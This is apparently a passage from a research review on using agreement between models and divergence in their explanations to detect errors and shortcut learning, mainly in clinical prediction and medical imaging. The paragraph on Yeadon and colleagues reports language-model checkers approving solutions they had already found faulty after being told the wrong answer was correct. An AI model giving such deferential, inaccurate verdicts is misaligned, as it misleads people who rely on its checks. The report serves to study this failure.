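Agreement can be falsely reassuring because models often make the same mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured how often four language models from different developers all gave the same wrong answer to a question. The questions came from MATH-500 (competition math), GPQA (graduate-level science), and MMLU-Pro (many subjects, with up to ten options per question).

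| Questions | All four gave the same wrong answer | Accuracy when all four agreed |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| GPQA | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 14.3% | 70.2% |

On math, the models' wrong answers usually differed, so unanimous answers were almost always correct. On the other two sets, more than a fifth of the unanimous answers were wrong. The shared GPQA errors came from conventions that all the models applied, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required a different one. Only 37 percent of the majority answers on GPQA were correct, so the rates may differ for models that perform better.

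Clinical predictions with yes/no labels lack the protection that math problems offer, because there is only one wrong answer and two models that are both wrong always agree. If two models each have an error rate of $e$ and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the probability that both are wrong is

$$e^2+\rho\,e(1-e)$$

Two models that are each wrong for 10 percent of patients would both be wrong for 1 percent if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.47, the average that Liu measured between models of different families, both would be wrong for 5.2 percent, which is more than half of each model's errors. By Liu's formula, four such models would all be wrong for 2.7 percent of patients, compared with 0.01 percent if their errors were independent.

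A change in conditions can make shared errors more common without increasing disagreement. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) studied an ensemble of three models that predict what will happen when a simulated robot pushes a block. Under familiar conditions, disagreement identified the worst quarter of one-step predictions with an AUROC of 0.80. When the researchers made the floor slippery, the typical prediction error rose to 2.79 times its previous level, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its previous level. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2 percent of runs on the slippery floor, compared with 5 percent when nothing had changed. Changing the lighting, which doesn't affect how the block moves, increased disagreement by 13 percent.

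The models failed because they made almost no use of the block's motion, which is what reveals a slippery floor. When Khan and Šiljak removed the motion from the models' input images, the prediction error changed by only a few percent. More varied starting weights would probably not help, since models can't disagree about a change that none of them takes into account. The experiment covers a single task and a small ensemble with relatively little training, but the same problem applies to attributions. If no model uses a feature, comparing their SHAP scores will usually give no sign that the feature matters. Similarly, if a hospital switched to a laboratory test that gave higher creatinine readings, models that relied on creatinine would all overestimate risk, and their attributions could still match.

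This is a serious problem for the argument that divergence is a warning. That argument concerns features that stop occurring together under new conditions, but here disagreement was useful under familiar conditions and misleading under new ones.

### How often a right answer has a faulty basis

Even when two models agree on the right answer, one of them may have reached it through a bad argument. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) estimate how common this is in written solutions. They collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 difficult physics questions. Physicists and language models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements.

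Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the right answer, and 24 of those contained an error. Eight of the errors were in attempts that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation that left the answer unchanged. Only two solutions, or 1.3 percent of those with right answers, had a substantive fault in the argument supporting the answer. One of them addressed whether adding a mute to a violin lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model argued that the amplitude falls, which is a different quantity, but the frequency also falls, so the answer was right.

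Faults this rare are very hard to find by flagging. If a score flagged 60 percent of the faulty arguments and 35 percent of the others, as in the invented example at the start of this section, only about 2 percent of the flagged right answers would have a substantive fault.

The 1.3 percent figure is uncertain and shouldn't be applied to clinical models. The two groups of annotators agreed only 79 percent of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and knowing the right answer may have made them overlook subtle faults. More importantly, a language model constructs a new argument for every question, whereas a model that has learned a shortcut can use it for every patient. If a kidney model relies on whether a laboratory value is "unknown", most of its right answers could have the same faulty basis.

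The study also shows directly how agreement can reduce scrutiny. Yeadon and colleagues had seven language models check flawed solutions with wrong answers. They then told the checkers that the solution's own wrong answer was known to be correct. The checkers flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. In 177 checks, a model had found the exact faulty step without seeing an answer. In 98 of these, the model approved the same solution after being told that its wrong answer was correct. People might not react the same way, but a doctor who sees that two models agree has a similar reason to stop checking for errors.

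### The missing test

No published study appears to have tested whether divergence between models' attributions finds errors once confidence and prediction disagreement are taken into account. The clinical calibrator in the previous section mixed divergence with XGBoost's confidence, and Thackshanaramana calls the reliability score a heuristic without formal guarantees. A proper test would need these steps:

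1. Train two models and fix their labels. Use patients from a later year or another hospital whose outcomes are known and who played no part in training.
2. Compute both models' SHAP scores with the same version of SHAP, background data and output scale, and average enough runs to remove most of the noise.
3. Record each model's confidence and the difference between their risk estimates.
4. On half of the patients, fit one model that predicts errors from confidence and prediction disagreement, and another that also uses attribution divergence.
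5. On the other half, compare the two models' AUROC and the number of errors each would catch if doctors could review 10 percent of the cases.
6. Repeat the comparison after shuffling the divergence scores among patients with similar confidence and prediction disagreement. A real gain should disappear.

A test of explanation disagreement needs to control for prediction disagreement, because the two tend to occur together. *Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (2023) found that image models with more similar heatmaps usually agreed more often in their predictions. The control should also include predictions on slightly altered versions of each case. In *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency*, Singh, Keane and Pakrashi (2026) give the example of ten admissions models that all accept one applicant but split evenly over another whose grade average is 0.01 lower. Comparing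 the predictions for both applicants reveals that the agreement on the first is fragile, without using any attributions.

The most important results would be for patients whom both models label the same way, because comparing labels can't find errors that the models share. The models' explanations might diverge more when the shared label is wrong. They might also diverge less, because agreement is more reliable when the models rely on independent evidence, so the test has to allow for either direction. It also needs a large sample, because at an error rate of 10 percent, estimating the AUROC of a weak signal to within 0.02 takes roughly 900 errors and 9,000 patients.

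Two recent studies come close to testing this. The first, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), used 32 datasets to compare cases that every model got right with cases that every model got wrong. It found that explanation quality was not always associated with correct predictions. It scored each explanation on properties such as faithfulness and complexity, but didn't measure how much the models' explanations differed from one another.

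In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) ran nearly the whole test, but with a different explanation score. They trained two neural networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each finding that a network reported, they measured how strongly the explanation concentrated on the chest. They then checked whether this score helped detect false alarms when combined with the network's confidence and the difference between its predictions for the image and its mirror image.

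Adding the explanation score to confidence didn't improve error detection. When the researchers fitted the detector at the training hospital, the results rule out an AUROC gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site. Confidence was a modest but more reliable signal, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.69. For one network, the relationship between the score and errors changed direction between hospitals. At the training hospital, after accounting for confidence, explanations that concentrated more on the chest were slightly more likely to accompany false alarms. In Hanoi they were more likely to accompany correct findings, so using the score there lowered the AUROC by 0.023. Much of the change probably came from a different mix of findings, but hospital staff wouldn't know that mix in advance.

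Chapagai and colleagues' results also weaken Poudel and Veksler's finding that explanations of misclassified lung scans mostly highlighted regions outside the lungs. Chapagai and colleagues had thousands of errors, while Poudel and Veksler had only a handful, and for most of the false alarms, the explanations focused on the chest as much as they did for correct findings. Since Chapagai and colleagues computed SHAP explanations for both networks, they could also measure how much the explanations differ on findings that both networks report, and check whether that difference predicts false alarms.

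## Choosing a comparison model to expose a shortcut

Even if divergence between two networks predicted false alarms, radiologists wouldn't know which network was at fault or what it had learned. Two models an analyst already has usually differ in several ways, such as model class, random seed and training patients, and any of these can change the attributions. If both models learned the same shortcut, their attributions may hardly differ.

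An analyst who already suspects a shortcut can build a second model to test for it. Suppose a model that predicts kidney injury seems to rely on whether a laboratory value is "unknown". The analyst trains a model of the same class on data in which unknown values are equally common among patients with and without kidney injury, so the new model is unlikely to learn the shortcut. The analyst also retrains copies of the original to see how much attributions vary between training runs. If the original and all its copies give the unknown value far more weight than the comparison model does, the shortcut is the most likely cause of the difference.

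### How OSCAR compares three models

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a procedure called OSCAR, which tests whether an image classifier relies on cues to a sensitive attribute, such as a patient's sex. OSCAR grew out of the group's earlier work on brain scans. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues, 2025) reported sex and race shortcuts in models that diagnose Alzheimer's disease from those scans.

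OSCAR uses three models. The test model is the one under audit. The baseline learns the same diagnosis from data balanced by sex, and the attribute model learns to predict sex from those balanced data. The comparison has five steps:

1. Compute a heatmap of attributions for each model on every test image.
2. Divide all images into the same regions and average the attributions within each region.
3. Rank the regions within each image, then take each region's median rank over all images. This gives one profile per model.
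4. Measure how closely the test model's profile matches the attribute model's profile.
5. Shuffle the regions 10,000 times to see how often a match this close arises by chance.

A plain pairwise correlation between the two profiles isn't enough, because all three models may favor the middle of the image, where the lungs are. The partial correlation removes whatever the baseline can explain. With $T$ for the test model, $A$ for the attribute model and $B$ for the baseline, it is

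$$\rho_{\text{partial}}=\frac{r_{TA}-r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}}$$

where each $r$ is a pairwise correlation. If $r_{TA}=0.8$, $r_{TB}=0.5$ and $r_{AB}=0.4$, the partial correlation is 0.76, so the test model resembles the attribute model in ways that the baseline doesn't. If $r_{TA}$ were only 0.2, the partial correlation would be zero. OSCAR's third measure, the deviation correlation, removes the baseline's influence from the test model's profile but not from the attribute model's. It equals the partial correlation multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r_{AB}^2}$, or 0.69 in the first example.

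### Results on chest X-rays and brain scans

Achara and colleagues built the shortcuts into the training data themselves. On CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, the models had to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs. Of the test model's 10,000 training images, 99.5 percent showed either a woman with effusion or a man without it. The brain scans came from ADNI, a long-running Alzheimer's study. The test model was trained on scans from 320 people, including only four healthy men and two women with Alzheimer's disease.

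| Data | Network | Partial correlation | Attribute model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | ResNet50 | 0.90 to 0.92 | 92.4% |
| Chest X-rays | InceptionV3 | 0.76 to 0.80 | 88.6% |
| Brain scans | ResNet50 (3D version) | 0.89 | 79.3% |

The ranges cover different ways of dividing the images. These correlations are high, but the test was easy. When sex and diagnosis match in 99.5 percent of the training images, learning to predict diagnosis is almost the same as learning to predict sex, so the two models should focus on similar regions.

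A better test is whether the correlation falls as the shortcut weakens. The researchers raised the share of mismatched training images in steps to 40 percent. On the X-rays, the partial correlation fell toward zero, while accuracy rose for the combination of sex and diagnosis on which the model did worst. Throughout, a simple classifier could predict sex about equally well from the network's internal features. For ResNet50, the classifier's AUROC was 0.924 when the shortcut was strongest and 0.909 for the balanced baseline. The partial correlation therefore seems to track whether a model uses sex, which the internal features alone don't reveal.

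The deviation correlation changed little on the X-rays. Achara and colleagues attribute this to cues spread over the whole image, but the formula suggests a simpler explanation. If the baseline and the attribute model stay the same, the deviation correlation is the partial correlation times a constant, which is small when those two models rank the regions similarly.

The shuffling test probably makes the results look more certain than they are. It treats regions as interchangeable, but neighboring regions tend to have similar scores. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, which works from a network's last convolutional layer. For ResNet50 and images of this size, that layer gives a map of 7 by 7 values. When the map is stretched over a finer grid, neighboring regions get their scores partly from the same values.

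To check stability, the researchers trained each model with 100 random seeds, and the pairwise and partial correlations changed little. This is encouraging, given how much single explanations vary between seeds. Averaging over 1,000 images helps explain the stability. But the main stability test used photographs of faces, with hair color as the label and gender as the attribute, so it is weaker evidence about X-rays, where the cues are less localized.

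### Suppressing the suspected regions

A correlation between heatmaps doesn't prove that the highlighted regions affect the predictions. Achara and colleagues tested whether they do by weakening the internal features from regions linked to the attribute model and strengthening those linked to the baseline. As a control, they moved the same weights to the wrong places. The table shows accuracy for the worst-served group.

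| Data | Network | Before | After | Weights in the wrong places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | ResNet50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| Faces | InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| Chest X-rays | InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The effect on faces is large, and for ResNet50 it clearly depends on where the weights are. On X-rays, the treatment barely helped one network and slightly hurt the other. The researchers didn't try it on the brain scans because they would have had to fit the maps to each person's anatomy.

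A follow-up by the same group, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026), tested the regions more directly. It compared the three models image by image and grouped images with similar patterns. It then covered an eighth of each image and measured the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served combinations of sex and diagnosis. For ResNet50 on chest X-rays, covering the shortcut regions typical of an image's group narrowed the gap by 5.9 percentage points, but covering random regions narrowed it by 5.7. For a vision transformer, covering the group's regions narrowed the gap by 7.3 points, while covering regions chosen separately for each image widened it by 3.2.

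Changing the transformer's internal features worked better. With the group maps, this cut the gap from about 37 points to 24 and raised accuracy by 3 points, but it did almost nothing for ResNet50. According to the follow-up, its maps should not be read as causal evidence. A region can count toward the shortcut because both models rank it lower than the baseline would predict, even if neither model relies on it.

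The follow-up also used these patterns to find errors. The researchers estimated each group's error rate on half of the test images, then ranked the other half by risk. The riskiest fifth contained substantially more than a fifth of the errors. Comparing models' attributions can therefore help locate mistakes, at least when the shortcut is planted and half of the images are labelled. However, the researchers mainly compared their ranking with random selection, which is much easier to beat than the model's own confidence. Some groups also consisted almost entirely of one sex, so the method may only have identified the patients for whom a biased model was bound to be wrong.

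OSCAR can only test attributes that the analyst has named and that have labels. For example, a hospital that tests for a shortcut based on patients' sex will learn nothing about one based on scanner type.

### Shortcuts that people overlook

Early COVID-19 research showed how easily researchers can miss such shortcuts. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* argued that X-ray models with very high reported accuracy had probably learned spurious features and would do very poorly on images from new sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed in 2021 that such models could rely on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, as *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* recounts. Achara and colleagues cite the 2021 study for one such factor, the text markers printed on X-rays. A heatmap that highlights a marker suggests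 a possible shortcut, which researchers can check by covering the markers and testing the model at other hospitals.

A heatmap can't highlight some shortcuts because they have no specific location in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) found that image contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray machine and its settings, can serve as shortcuts for detecting COVID-19. It proposed training "detective" models to look for them.

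Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found that people struggle with shortcuts even when explanations make them visible. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), they put every bird in a training set against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting network classified empty backgrounds with 97 percent accuracy, and its attributions emphasized the background. In a study with 54 participants, most of those who saw explanations of a similar shortcut model noticed that the highlighted areas were unexpected, but some still recommended the model for sale.

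Attributions also failed to reveal wrong training labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10 percent of the training labels, then compared explanations of the same image from a model trained with the image's correct label and one trained with the wrong label. The explanations' similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, on a scale where 1 means identical.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues' second study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), compared shortcut models directly with clean ones. They pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as reliant on the shortcut if adding the tag moved more than 85 percent of other images into the pre-puberty class, and as clean if it moved fewer than 10 percent. The table gives the similarity between the two models' heatmaps.

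| Attribution method | X-rays without the tag | X-rays with the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.75 | 0.68 |

For three of the four methods, the heatmaps were more alike on images with the tag, which is where the models' reasons differed most. The clean model's heatmaps also highlighted the tag, so an analyst could have wrongly concluded that it had learned the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown shortcut. The low similarity scores on images without the tag are harder to interpret, because two clean models with different seeds might score just as low.

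Two hundred people then rated whether they would recommend a model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5. With no explanation, the median rating for a shortcut model was 4. With SmoothGrad heatmaps, it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible shortcuts. Only one group rejected the model, with a median of 2. Its members had received the warning and used a method that measures how much a model relies on a concept the user names.

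The heatmaps may still contain information about whether a model uses a shortcut. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean models for each of three planted artifacts: a small square, a stripe and random noise. They then trained a classifier to identify which kind of model had produced a single heatmap, and tested it on 60 models it had not seen. The classifier was right 72 to 83 percent of the time on simple drawings of two-dimensional shapes, and 99 to 100 percent of the time on three-dimensional scenes. It was nearly as accurate on scenes that had no artifact and came from a class the shortcut didn't involve, where the researchers could see no obvious sign of the shortcut.

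Cardozo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps often contain evidence that people can't see, but they didn't test this in a user study. The classifier also learned from dozens of models with exactly the artifact it had to detect, an advantage that a hospital lacks. Its near-perfect accuracy on unaffected images suggests that it may have detected some side effect of the altered training data rather than reliance on the artifact.

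Recent work gives little reason to expect software to reliably find shortcuts that nobody has named in advance. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested a method that clusters heatmaps to reveal a model's different strategies. The method struggled when the features were complex or when very few images lacked the shortcut. Such images were also too rare in the validation data for the researchers to choose reliably between corrected models. A balanced baseline has the same problem, since it needs enough patients who don't fit the pattern.

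### Changing what a model can learn

Researchers can also test a suspected shortcut without explanations, by changing how much a model learns about it. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) trained 125 versions of a chest X-ray model, varying how strongly training encouraged or discouraged the model from representing the patient's age. They checked whether versions that represented age better were less fair, meaning that their error rates varied more with age. They did the same for race in detecting heart enlargement, and for age in detecting acne. In the table, a positive correlation means the versions with more information about the attribute were less fair.

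| Diagnosis | Attribute | Correlation | Shortcut detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | Age | 0.22 | Yes, weak |
| Effusion, age gap between sick and healthy widened | Age | 0.67 | Yes, strong |
| Effusion, age gap removed | Age | −0.12 | No |
| Enlarged heart | Race | 0.47 | Yes |
| Acne | Age | 0.18 | No |

A model's ability to predict a patient's age wasn't enough to make it unfair. Among effusion models that predicted age about equally well, performance differed by 1.6 percent per decade of age when the training data were balanced and by 47 percent when they were biased.

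The acne result shows why a comparison needs an intervention. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average, the model represented age well, and it missed more cases in older patients. This pattern suggests a shortcut, but reducing the information about age didn't reliably make the model fairer. The result was borderline, though, since the correlation of 0.18 just missed statistical significance and a correlation of 0.22 counted as a shortcut for effusion.

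### Testing a clinical table

The same design should work for tabular data, although it still needs to be tested there. Suppose the suspected shortcut is whether a patient's lactate result is "unknown". Lactate builds up in the blood in severe illness, and doctors measure it mostly when they are worried about a patient, so "unknown" predicts low risk. The measured value may be sound evidence, and dropping the whole lactate column would remove it along with the shortcut.

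The analyst should first change "unknown" to "normal" for individual patients and see whether the model's prediction changes. If it does, the next step is to train two comparison models of the same class:

1. For the first, replace each unknown result with one from a similar patient who had the test. This hides whether the doctor ordered it.
2. For the second, keep "unknown" but weight the patients so that it no longer predicts kidney injury overall.

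With $u$ for whether the result is unknown and $y$ for the outcome, the weight is

$$w(u,y)=\frac{P(u)\,P(y)}{P(u,y)}$$

For example, a dataset might have 1,000 patients, 400 of them with kidney injury. Lactate is unknown for 40 of these 400 and for 300 of the other 600, which is 34 percent of all patients. If missing lactate were unrelated to injury, about 136 of the 400 would have an unknown result, so each of the 40 gets a weight of 3.4. The comparison model is less stable because 40 patients now represent 136.

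Other features can still reveal whether lactate was tested, since patients without a lactate test may lack several other tests too. The analyst can check for this by training a third model, like OSCAR's attribute model, to predict from the remaining features whether lactate was unknown. An AUROC near 0.5 suggests that hiding the lactate code was enough. A high AUROC means that the first comparison model could still have learned the shortcut through other columns, so the analyst should treat all the test-ordering codes as a single suspected shortcut.

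Next, the analyst computes SHAP scores for the original and comparison models, using the same background data and several seeds for each. A larger score for "unknown" in the original than in the reweighted model would confirm that the models rely on it to different degrees. The analyst also needs outcomes from another hospital, ideally one that orders lactate tests by different rules or for every patient. A test there no longer means that a doctor was worried, so a model with the shortcut should give too many false alarms.

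These invented error rates show how to read the results.

| Original and comparison model, first hospital | Original and comparison model, second hospital | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 12% | 22% and 13% | Error: the original relied on the first hospital's ordering habits |
| 10% and 10% | 13% and 13% | Harmless substitution, if the labels also match for nearly every patient |
| 10% and 14% | 12% and 16% | The feature carries sound evidence that the comparison model lacks |
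| 10% and 12% | 22% and 22% | Both models share a fault, or something else changed |

Matching labels matter in the second row because two models can have equal error rates but make errors on different patients. This result would occur if two collinear features stayed correlated at both hospitals, or if the two models had learned equivalent rules. Data from a third hospital could still distinguish these cases.

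The verdict also needs a margin of error. Suppose that among 1,000 patients at the second hospital, each model is wrong about 20 patients whom the other gets right. The measured error rates are equal, with a margin of about 1.2 percentage points either way, so the true rates could still differ by one point. If instead only the original model is wrong about 110 patients and only the comparison model is wrong about 20, the original's error rate is 9 points higher, with a margin of about 2.2 points.

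The comparison has to include the second hospital's ordinary mix of patients, for whom sound evidence should still improve the predictions. Patients who break the expected pattern, such as those with an unknown lactate result who develop kidney injury anyway, help to locate a shortcut's errors, but they can't show on their own that a feature is unsound. Even creatinine would look like a shortcut in a test limited to patients whose creatinine was misleading.
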